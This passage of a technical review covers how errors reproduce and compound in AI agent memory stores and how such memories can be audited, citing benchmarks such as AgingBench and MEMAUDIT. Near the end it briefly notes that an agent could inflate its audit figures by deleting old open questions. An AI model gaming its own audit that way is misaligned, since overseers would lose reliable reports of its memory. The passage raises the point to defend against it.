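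Some of the deleted records looked similar to the new task but led the agent to a very different solution. Such a record may still be correct. For example, a correct plan for an ordinary Friday evening would be a poor guide to the evening when tickets for a popular concert go on sale.

### Rules that return after deletion

Deleting a false record leaves behind the logs of what the agent did because of it. Suppose that in April the booking agent wrote itself a rule, "run both workers at full speed on busy evenings", and followed it for weeks. In June someone deletes the rule, but the logs of those evenings still show two workers at full speed and payments going through. When the agent next looks for lessons in its logs, it may write the same rule again.

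A mistaken rule influences a run, the agent stores the run, and a later summary of stored runs produces a new rule with the same mistake. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. Deleting the first rule doesn't change the stored runs or any other rules the agent has already drawn from them.

The direct evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at most. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. They then traced each new rule to its ancestors, the rules the agent read during the runs that produced it. In most of the six settings, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. But the agent may retrieve some rules mostly on hard tasks, which would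 make both an old rule and its descendant look harmful even if neither caused a failure.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores the runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent either reads similar past runs or has a model write guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, set out a plan, or warn against earlier mistakes. The system chooses among these options by how well each has done on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call and a bonus for options it has rarely tried. The system discards the guidance after the task.

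The researchers tested this design with three models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then faced tasks it had not practised on. The table gives the percentage it completed.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Stored runs | Stored rules | Stored runs and rules | Stored runs, temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
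| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
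| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Stored rules were usually better than no memory, but adding them to stored runs lowered the score in seven of the nine settings. With Llama on ScienceWorld, the combination did worse than no memory. ExpeL, an older system that keeps general rules, also did worse than no memory in three settings. The gap was largest with Llama on ALFWorld, where ExpeL completed 7.2% of tasks, compared with 29.3% without memory.

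Other methods outscored the new design in two settings, both with Gemma. On ScienceWorld, the combination of stored runs and rules scored 56.3%, and on ALFWorld, Reflexion, a system that keeps written reflections on past attempts, scored 98.0%. Both leads are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

Another test isolated the effect of storage. When the agent wrote guidance the same way but kept it for later tasks, Llama's score on ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score with no memory. Qwen's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Storing the guidance did harm here, but the test doesn't distinguish between old mistakes recurring in new rules and the agent continuing to use the old rules. Screening the rules gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted each rule before storage, the score on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for a memory made only of rules, but adding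 the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Discarding the guidance doesn't completely remove the loop, because the stored runs still reflect the guidance the agent was following at the time, and a later summary can reintroduce it.

### A store that only grows

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to a form simple enough to analyse. Each run concerns one figure for an invented company. The store starts with ten records, and none are ever removed. In the main test, nine of the ten give the figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent reads eight records drawn at random, answers a question about the figure, and adds its answer to the store.

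Let *n* be the number of records, *f* the share of them that are false, and *k* the number the agent reads at a time. The copy function *γ*(*φ*) is the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a share *φ* of the *k* records are false. Averaging it over all possible draws gives *γ*_eff(*f*), and on average the false share changes at the rate

d*f*/d*t* = (*γ*_eff(*f*) − *f*) / *n*

The store therefore gets worse when the agent's answers are false more often than the records already there.

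This gives a threshold for a store that is almost entirely true. A draw rarely contains more than one false record, and contains one with probability about *kf*. If the agent never errs when all *k* records are true, then *γ*_eff(*f*) ≈ *kf* × *γ*(1/*k*), which exceeds *f* only if *γ*(1/*k*) > 1/*k*. With eight records per draw, a rare error spreads if the agent copies a single false record more than one time in eight. In 353 of 360 runs on 36 facts from Wikidata, this comparison matched the direction in which the store moved. The copying rates were measured during the same runs, so the result supports the explanation but isn't a forecast.

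The threshold doesn't predict what will happen to a store that starts out mostly false. The 220 such runs, with five models, split into two groups: 39 ended with at most 31% false records and 173 with at least 51%, with only 8 in between. The average was 79% false, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it.

The split comes from a sharp jump in the copy function. Gemma 3 27B gave a false answer only 10% of the time when six of its eight records were false, 93% when seven were, and every time when all eight were. A store that is 90% false is close to this jump, so a few true answers at the start reduce the false records in a typical draw enough for the model to recover, while a few false answers leave it reading almost only false records. In two of Gemma's runs, the first draw contained seven false records. The model answered correctly in one run and went on to give 148 true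 answers out of 150. In the other, it answered wrongly and never gave a true answer.

Another simulated agent gave false answers 30% of the time, regardless of what it had read. In 113 of 300 runs, its store ended between 35% and 50% false. The increase in copying as false records accumulate therefore explains why so few of the earlier agent's runs ended in this middle range.

A model often picked the true figure even when only a minority of the records contained it, which is odd because the company was invented and the model could not have known the figure beforehand. Something in the records presumably made one figure look more plausible, and this seems to have varied from fact to fact. In a set of runs with nine facts, all five models ended with mostly false stores on the same four facts and mostly true stores on the other five, so the outcome is less random than the two Gemma runs suggest.

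Models are also less likely to copy a false record about a fact they know well. When all eight records gave a false answer about a real fact, models copied it 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. For invented figures in the same comparison, they copied it every time. A private request limit is closer to an invented figure, because a model is unlikely to know it beforehand. More capable models do not necessarily avoid the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o did in 14 of 20.

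### The ceiling

Because the store never deletes anything, its true records stay in it and the false share can't reach 100%. If the store starts with *n*₀ records, of which *n*_false(0) are false, and later gains *W* unchecked answers and *R* verified records, the highest possible share is

*f*_max = (*n*_false(0) + *W*) / (*n*₀ + *W* + *R*)

If a store starts with ten records, nine of them false, and gains 150 false answers, the share of false records is (9 + 150) / (10 + 150) = 159/160, or 99.4%. Adding 40 verified records lowers it to 159/200, or 79.5%. Errors level off here, but this helps little, because a random draw of eight records from the store of 160 contains the only true one 5% of the time.

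In stores that were 90% false, four models gave the true figure only 13% to 23% of the time after one draw of records. When the researchers repeated the draw eight times, the true figure came up at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't mean the store has lost the right one, and asking again with different records can reveal a disagreement that doesn't show up in a single search.

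### Early and late corrections

Adding a verified record multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1). In a store of 10 records, this lowers it by about 9%, and in a store of 159 by about 0.6%. If the agent adds verified records at steps *t*ᵢ, the logarithm of the false share falls by about

*L* = Σ 1/(*n*₀ + *t*ᵢ)

For 15 verified records, *L* is 0.95 if they all come at the start, 0.33 if they are spread evenly over the 150 steps, and 0.10 if they all come at the end. Early corrections also change what the agent reads next, and therefore what it writes.

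Chen and colleagues tested this with 15 runs for each schedule. Without any verified records, 7 runs ended with a mostly false store. With 15 verified records, the number was 6 when they came at the end, 5 when they were spread evenly, and 3 when they came at the start. With 45, it was 1 when they came at the start and 7 when they came at the end, the same as with no verified records. The schedules ranked in the same order in a larger experiment with 220 runs each.

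In 12 of 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps already matched the final result. The researchers can't explain this. They first attributed it to the store's small size at the start, but they calculated that a run could still have ended either way until step 49.

For the booking agent, "early" means soon after the figure becomes wrong. A check in March would only have confirmed the limit of 100. A check in late June would come before the agent has repeated the old figure in summaries and plans. By December, the agent would already have many wrong notes, and a check would add only one correct one.

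### Filters, labels and search

A common safeguard is to store an answer only if it agrees with most of what the agent has just read. Chen and colleagues found that this filter helped all five models when one record in ten was false and harmed all five when nine in ten were. Three models that ended at 73%, 75% and 93% false without the filter all ended at 99.4% with it. Once most records are false, a true answer disagrees with most of what the agent reads, so the filter rejects it.

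Labels showing where each record came from reduced the number of mostly false stores in only two of five models. The agent's own answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so knowing that it had written a record was little help in deciding whether to believe it. Labels that tracked the truth did help, as Zhan and colleagues' authority labels had. Random labels did harm, leaving stores 86% false on average, which was closer to the result with deliberately misleading labels than to the halfway point of 66%.

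The agent's search method also affects the result. When Chen and colleagues replaced the random draw with similarity search on stores that began with one false record in ten, the share of runs that ended mostly false dropped from 53% to 3%. On stores that began with nine false records in ten, it rose from 93% to 100%. In a preliminary check, the search had returned the same eight records at every step, so new answers never displaced the old ones. As with the old and new request limits, the search cannot prefer the true record, and it tends to preserve whatever the store held at the beginning, true or false.

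### Rewriting the same summary

Many agents keep one running summary instead of separate records, and rewrite it after every step. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) defines the new memory as *p*ₜ = *f*(*g*, *p*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where *g* is the current subtask, *p*ₜ₋₁ the previous memory, *a*ₜ₋₁ the last action and *o*ₜ the latest observation. Because each version is an input to the next, an error can be copied from one summary to another without any search.

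In one run of a simulated task, an agent's memory held two false claims, that the agent was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot. It repeated that claim over several updates, even though the observations still showed an empty pot. Eventually the wording became vague and the claim disappeared without being corrected. The location error later came back.

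Choi and colleagues chose this run after the fact, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. It suggests that contrary evidence in plain view may not be enough to correct an error, and that a successful correction may not last. The researchers also warn that an error's disappearance isn't always an improvement, because a summary that drops its history loses true facts along with false ones. In the booking agent's case, a rewrite that removed the incorrect limit might also remove the note that nobody knows how the provider counts requests.

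### When memory improves with use

Some memories do not deteriorate as they grow. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the agents with strict checks kept improving as they stored more. *UMEM* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training a small model to write and organise notes for an agent whose own model stays fixed.

During training, the system answers three questions similar to the one each proposed note came from, both with and without the note. It rewards notes that turn wrong answers into right ones, penalizes notes that do the opposite, and gives a small reward to notes that shorten the reasoning behind an answer that was right anyway. A note that fits only the original question gets almost no reward. This scoring discourages overgeneral lessons that work once and then mislead.

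Ye and colleagues then gave the agents a continuous stream of tasks without resetting the memory. With GPT-5.1 as the acting model, success on ALFWorld rose from 61.9% without memory to 82.8% with it. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it rose from 41.0% to 50.8%, though the score on difficult science questions fell from 52.5% to 52.0%. They report that performance kept improving as the agents continued. In the same tests, Qwen3-8B answered 62% of multi-step questions correctly without memory but only 15% with ReMem, an earlier memory system.

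The main difference between the systems that improve and those that deteriorate is whether they judge correctness by something other than the agent's own notes. Xiong and colleagues' strict check used correct answers, and so did the training of UMEM's note-writing model. In Chen and colleagues' basic loop, nothing outside the store contradicted the agent. Errors compound without an outside check, especially when a new record only has to agree with old ones.

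Memory errors level off when the store has some kind of limit. In an append-only store, the share of false entries levels off just below 100%. A store that replaces its entries can instead settle at a steady share of wrong ones, as Chen and colleagues note in comparing their work with a study of such a store. Errors fade when verified records arrive early, or when the agent keeps judging old records by reliable results. An agent can also bring in outside evidence by going back to the original run before using a lesson, as WikiTrace does.

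### Would an open question interrupt the loop?

An agent could break the loop by leaving the question open when it stores its answer. Suppose that in July the agent finds notes giving both 100 and 60. It records that the limit is unsettled, with both figures as possible answers, instead of writing "the limit is 100". This adds no false statement to the store. If nine of a store's ten records were false, adding ten such entries would lower the false share to 9 in 20, or 45%.

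That would only dilute the error, because the store would still contain only one true record. The agent would need the provider's answer to correct the error. The entries would also have to change how the model reads the other records, and a model might skip over them. Kwon's experiments give some reason for hope, since none of the five models tested acted on a false claim worded as what "a user thinks".

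The agent must also have a reason to leave the question open. If its store has conflicting records, it would often find the conflict by searching several times. If the June notice never arrived, every note lists 100 and the agent has no conflict to find.

None of these experiments includes an open entry. Chen and colleagues propose the closest test but have not run it. Their memory store would still grow, but the agent would read candidate answers with probabilities, as in Liao and colleagues' BeliefMem, instead of plain records. Chen and colleagues decline to predict the result, because false answers might raise the probability of the false candidate just as they increase the number of false records.

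BeliefMem's published rule suggests that an agent's own repeated answers could raise a false candidate to the cap, just as copies of one email could. The true candidate would still be on the list, but the false one would score much higher. Keeping several answers is therefore unlikely to prevent this unless the agent's own repetitions don't count as evidence and only an outside source can close the question.

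A fair test would also need an agent that writes nothing when it is unsure. Writing nothing also keeps false statements out of the store, so without that comparison, a good result might not come from recording the open question.

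## How can an agent's memory be audited?

Corrections do the most good before an agent has repeated an error, so somebody has to look for errors early. An audit is such a check, carried out by a person or program other than the agent. It has to establish what the store holds, whether that is true and current, whether the agent can reach it, and whether it changes what the agent does. For the payment provider's request limit, the checks in July might be:

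| What to establish | Check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The store holds a limit | Read the whole store | The limit may be the old one |
| The limit is true and current | Compare it with the provider's account page | The agent's search may not return it |
| The agent can reach it | Run the agent's own search before a busy evening | The agent may read it and ignore it |
| It changes behaviour | Give the agent the same task with and without the record | Other tasks may turn out differently |

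Most memory benchmarks only mark the agent's final answers, so a low score does not show which of these checks the memory would fail.

### A history with known answers

An auditor of a real store seldom knows all the right answers. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, avoid this problem with AgingBench, a benchmark that generates an agent's history and its answer key together. It first appeared in May 2026, and the figures here come from a later revision. It measures four kinds of decline:

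| Kind of decline | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A summary drops the provider's limit | Share of facts missing from memory at the end |
| Interference | A search returns another provider's limit | Fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory |
| Revision | The agent answers "100" after the notice of 60 | Share of changed facts answered with a wrong version |
| Maintenance | A new model takes over the notes and drops the limit | Extra share of facts lost, compared with the same run without the change |

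In one test, a program inserts facts into a series of dated conversations. In one timeline, a user mentions a library membership number in an early session and the numbers of an uncle and a cousin in later ones. The same user changes coworking space 40 times in 200 sessions. Because the program placed every fact, it can work out the correct answer at any point. The agent's replies are names or numbers, so the test scores them with fixed rules instead of a language model.

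The benchmark covers six scenarios, including a research assistant, a household planner and a software project. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The main runs had 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens, with questions asked at ten points between sessions 8 and 50. When given the whole history, a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, answered 99.0% of the questions correctly, so nearly all the questions have a clear answer.

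### Finding the stage that failed

To find out where a memory fails, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions:

- Normal: the agent uses its own notes and its own search.
- Perfect retrieval: whatever the agent searches for, it receives every relevant record in its own store, including records with competing values.
- Perfect writing and retrieval: the agent receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, again with the competing values.

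Suppose an agent answers 50% of the questions correctly under normal conditions, 65% with perfect retrieval, and 90% with perfect writing and retrieval. The losses are:

- retrieval: 65 − 50 = 15 points
- writing: 90 − 65 = 25 points
- use: 100 − 90 = 10 points

Together they account for all 50 points of error. The developer should look at writing first, but better notes alone might not gain 25 points, because the agent's search could still miss them. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the results as a guide to which stage needs repair, not as an exact breakdown of causes.

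The loss in use is also a lower bound, because the third condition gives the agent unusually clean evidence. With Mem0 at session 50, the agent failed on 2% of questions when it saw only the relevant passages, but on 20% when the test mixed those passages into the text the agent had retrieved.

The same wrong answer can need different fixes, depending on the stage at which memory failed. In one example, a user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while another app, belonging to Alex, works with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank the user's app works with, six of seven systems answered "StarlingBank". Perfect retrieval corrected three of them, including one that simply searched the raw history, so those three needed better search. The other three answered correctly only when given the original conversations, so they needed better notes. Mem0, for example, had stored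 "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and had no record linking ZephyrBank to PennyTrack.

### What declines, and what a new model changes

The table shows losses in percentage points (lower is better) for seven of the ten systems. GPT-6 Luna maintained the memory and answered the questions.

| System | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
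|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0 | 37 | 54 | Not applicable |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Latest session plus a summary | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

Systems that keep everything lose few facts but often answer with an old value. The last system in the table tracks the latest values but loses nearly all the facts that never changed. Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that no system is best on all four measures, but two come close. With Claude Haiku 5.5, neither SimpleMem nor the notebook lost more than 6 points on any measure.

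A stronger model helps only with the stages it carries out. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna throughout raised accuracy on facts at session 50 from 19% to 87% for the notebook, which the model writes itself, but only from 58% to 62% for the search over the raw history, where the model just reads the results.

In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues replaced, at session 30, the model that maintains the memory, but kept the same model for reading it. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o-mini, the memory kept 21 points more of its early facts than when GPT-4o-mini continued. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-6 Luna, the memory lost 18 points more than when GPT-6 Luna continued. These effects varied widely between timelines, so the effect in a single deployment could be quite different.

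Switching to a newer model can also make an agent's memory less reliable. In the system that keeps the latest session plus a summary, the share of early facts lost rose by 64 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5. Results barely changed for stores that agents search instead of rewriting. A company that replaces the model behind a self-rewriting memory should save a copy of the memory first and compare it with the new version a few weeks later.

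A program that monitors the number of records in an agent's memory would catch a sudden loss, such as one run in which GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and left five. It would miss what happened in another run, where a line about a user's favourite cosmetics brand moved closer to the end of GPT-6 Luna's summary as the summary grew, until the word limit cut it off.

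Direct questions also overstate how well memory guides an agent's behaviour. An auditor can ask the agent to draft an email to "my current nutritionist" instead of asking who the user's nutritionist is. Accuracy fell across the systems tested when the question was replaced with a task like this. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the agent asked the user for the missing name in only a minority of them. Li and colleagues found a similar gap with their macaron recipe. An auditor should therefore test memory through the tasks it is supposed to support.

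### Reconstructing a user from the store

AgingBench mostly evaluates a memory through the agent's answers, while *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) examines what the agent has stored. Its 50 simulated users each have 31 hidden traits, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affects how the user makes decisions. Each user asks for help with ordinary tasks that should bring out these traits without naming them.

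Afterwards, a language model tries to reconstruct each trait from either the whole store or only the five records that the memory system's search returns. Another model call grades each reconstruction from 0 to 1.

| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovered from the whole store | Recovered from five records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | Not applicable |
| Raw log | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
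| Mem0 | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Mem-T | 99.9% | 0.13 | 0.47 |

An agent without memory completed as many tasks as the agents with memory, so success at these tasks doesn't measure memory. The two recovery scores show that evidence is often in the store but not retrieved. Of the 1,550 traits, the auditing model recovered 961 from Mem0's whole store but only 628 from the retrieved records, about a third fewer. For A-Mem, the drop was about a fifth. Mem-T scored low for the whole store because its stores averaged 471 records of about 1,000 characters each, often more than the model could read at once.

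One-off events were the hardest traits to recover. From the whole store, the other three systems scored 0.42 to 0.45 on events and 0.76 to 0.77 on preferences about how the assistant should help. Recovering an event usually meant connecting it with its consequence. An open question has a similar structure, so the booking agent's question about how the provider counts requests is of little use if the store no longer links it to the workers' speed.

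The raw log scored only 0.62, even though it contains every word of the conversations. Writing to memory cannot explain the shortfall, so some of it must come from the user, the model that reconstructs the traits or the model that grades them. Ma and colleagues had a model sort the failures by cause and asked people to check a sample. In 71 of 86 cases, the people agreed with the model on whether the user had revealed the trait. Of 30 failures that the model attributed to memory, they confirmed that the user had revealed the trait in 22. The test therefore probably attributes too many failures to memory, although the comparison between the whole store and the five retrieved records doesn't depend on those labels.

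Some lists of papers include a benchmark called *MEMPROBE*. It is the same work under another title, with a nearly identical abstract and the same 50 users and 1,550 traits, so it adds no independent evidence.

### What users can see and correct

People who use an assistant can do part of an audit themselves. The companies' help pages describe the controls:

| Assistant | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the user can trace |
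|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details | Correct or delete remembered information | Sources below a reply, possibly incomplete |
| Claude | Everything it remembers, by topic | Edit or delete a topic | Links to past chats that it searched |
| Gemini | Information the user asked it to save | Edit or delete an item | Labels for saved information and past chats, which can be wrong |
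| Copilot | A list of saved memories | Delete an item | A notice when it saves something |

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources listed under a reply "may not show every factor" that shaped it. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini may display its label for saved information incorrectly, and Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* gives the same warning about the label for past chats. Microsoft says that Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated details without a request from the user.

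Deleting a memory may not remove the information, because copies can exist elsewhere. A ChatGPT user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, along with any copies in files or connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to the information less. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that deleting a chat does not delete the memories Claude made from it. For information from a connected app, Google tells users to both delete the chats and disconnect the app, because either step alone leaves Gemini with a copy.

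According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 in OpenAI's own tests. Users still have reason to check its memory, because they can't tell from an average which of their own facts ChatGPT has wrong. None of the controls in the table lists the questions that an assistant has left open.

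Developers can see more. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory in the company's hosted agents creates a new version that nobody can edit. An auditor can see which session changed the note about the limit and restore the old text by writing it back. The session's event log also includes the agent's reads, so the auditor can check whether the agent opened the note before it set the workers' speed. A logged read would show that the agent had access to the limit, but not that the limit influenced its choice.

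Anthropic may delete old versions from this history after 30 days, except for the recent versions of notes that still exist. If the booking agent deleted its March note in June, an auditor who started in December might find no trace of it unless the company had exported the history.

### A proposed audit of open questions

None of these tests covers an agent's list of open questions. The audit proposed below combines parts of the tests with the question record described earlier, and nobody has tested it.

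| Measure | How to calculate it | What a poor result suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of open entries | Days since the agent opened the entry, and days since it last looked for an answer | The agent writes questions down but does not return to them | Some questions stay open because nobody can answer them yet |
| Share closed with evidence | Entries closed with an outside source that supports the answer, divided by all entries that left the open list | The agent accepts guesses or loses entries | The source may since have gone out of date |
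| Share reopened | Closed entries that the agent later reopened, divided by all closed entries | The agent accepts weak answers | A share of zero may mean that the agent never checks again |
| Planted gaps recorded | Gaps that the agent recorded, divided by gaps that the auditor planted | The agent does not notice what it doesn't know | Planted gaps may be easier to notice than real ones |

The average age of an agent's open questions can hide how old the most important one is. A list of 50 questions with a median age of nine days looks healthy even if one of them, such as how a provider counts requests, has been open for months. The auditor should therefore start with the questions that a current decision depends on, and sort those by age.

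When an auditor calculates the share of open questions that the agent closed with evidence, the total has to include entries that disappeared. Suppose that 30 entries left the list of open questions in three months. The agent closed 18 with a supporting source and 6 without one, and it lost the other 6 when it rewrote its notes. The share closed with evidence is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Leaving out the lost entries would raise it to 18 out of 24, or 75%. The auditor also has to open each source to check that it supports the answer.

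The auditor needs a comparison to interpret the share of questions an agent reopened. Reopening a question can be correct, as it was for the booking agent when the forum post turned out to concern another product. An agent that never reopens a question may have good answers, or it may never recheck them. To find out which, the auditor can check a random sample of closed entries against current sources and count how many should be open.

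The other three measures cover only questions that the agent wrote down, so the auditor has to plant gaps in simulated sessions to find out what the agent misses. In one session, the agent might set up text messages to customers through a new provider whose instructions give a message limit but don't explain how the provider counts messages. A matching session would include the explanation, so the agent should not open a question. Without the matching sessions, an agent could score perfectly by recording every doubt.

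Later tasks can then show where a question gets lost. Suppose the auditor plants 20 gaps and follows each one:

| Stage | Gaps remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent records the question | 14 | 6 |
| Its search finds the question when a task depends on it | 10 | 4 |
| It acts more cautiously because of the question | 7 | 3 |

To confirm the last row, the auditor would repeat each task after removing the question from the store. If the agent is just as cautious, the record made no difference. Twenty gaps give only a rough estimate of how often the agent records them. If it records 14, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 48% to 85%. If it recorded 70 out of 100, the interval would be about 60% to 78%.

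The auditor should run these tests on a copy of the store. In the live store, planted gaps would be false records, and the agent might save the auditor's questions as new memories. Some systems, including MemoryOS, also change when someone reads them, so Zhu and colleagues tested MemoryOS on a copy.

Ordinary code, rather than the model, should do the audit's counting. When GPT-6 Luna was shown the full history of a value that had changed 30 times, it gave the current value correctly 83% of the time but the number of versions only 6% of the time. A model would probably do no better at counting how often it had reopened a question. The code should take its counts from the version history or a tamper-evident log, because an agent could otherwise improve its figures by deleting old questions.

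### Cost, privacy and shared errors

Simulated tests are fairly cheap. Running a memory system through 18 of AgingBench's 50-session timelines cost a total of $1 to $18 in model calls, not counting calls whose results Zhu and colleagues had already saved. Checking whether real answers are true takes more work, because someone has to open the provider's page or write to its support staff. The auditor can limit this work by checking a random sample plus every belief that affects payments, just as periodic checks of model-written wikis cover only some pages.

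Reading a whole store also exposes everything in it, so a method for auditing memory can be used to profile people. Ma and colleagues' model recovered roughly 60% of the traits it was looking for about each user from three of the stores, although no task had included a direct request for them.

Access rules that protect users can make audits harder. In organisations that use Claude, Anthropic does not let owners view members' individual memories, and the audit log doesn't record members' edits. This protects members from their employer, but it also prevents the employer from reconstructing how a memory went wrong. Exporting old versions allows a later audit, but it also keeps information that a user may have wanted to delete.

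Anthropic's developer tools offer a partial solution called redaction, which removes the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when. Auditors can also use an invented history with planted gaps, which contains no real user's data. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy as an open problem. They also found that none of the 26 benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain of provenance.

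An auditor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In Ma and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed the traits, graded the reconstructions and judged whether the user had revealed each trait. The researchers graded the results again with other models, and the main rankings held except where scores had been almost equal. This supports the rankings, but different models can still make the same mistakes. AgingBench doesn't use a model as a judge, but language models helped write and check its questions, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge may favour some of the models tested.

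An audit can be much less effective when the auditor and the agent make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 closed questions have wrong answers, and the auditor usually misses one error in five. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it misses 4 wrong answers. If 10 of the 20 errors come from a source that the auditor also trusts, it misses all 10 of those and 2 of the other 10, for a total of 12.

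An auditor that reads only the booking agent's notes is in this position, even if it uses a better model than the agent, so it also has to check the provider's account page. Someone also has to check the auditor's own error rate, which they can do by adding a few questions with deliberately wrong answers to the copy and counting how many the auditor catches.
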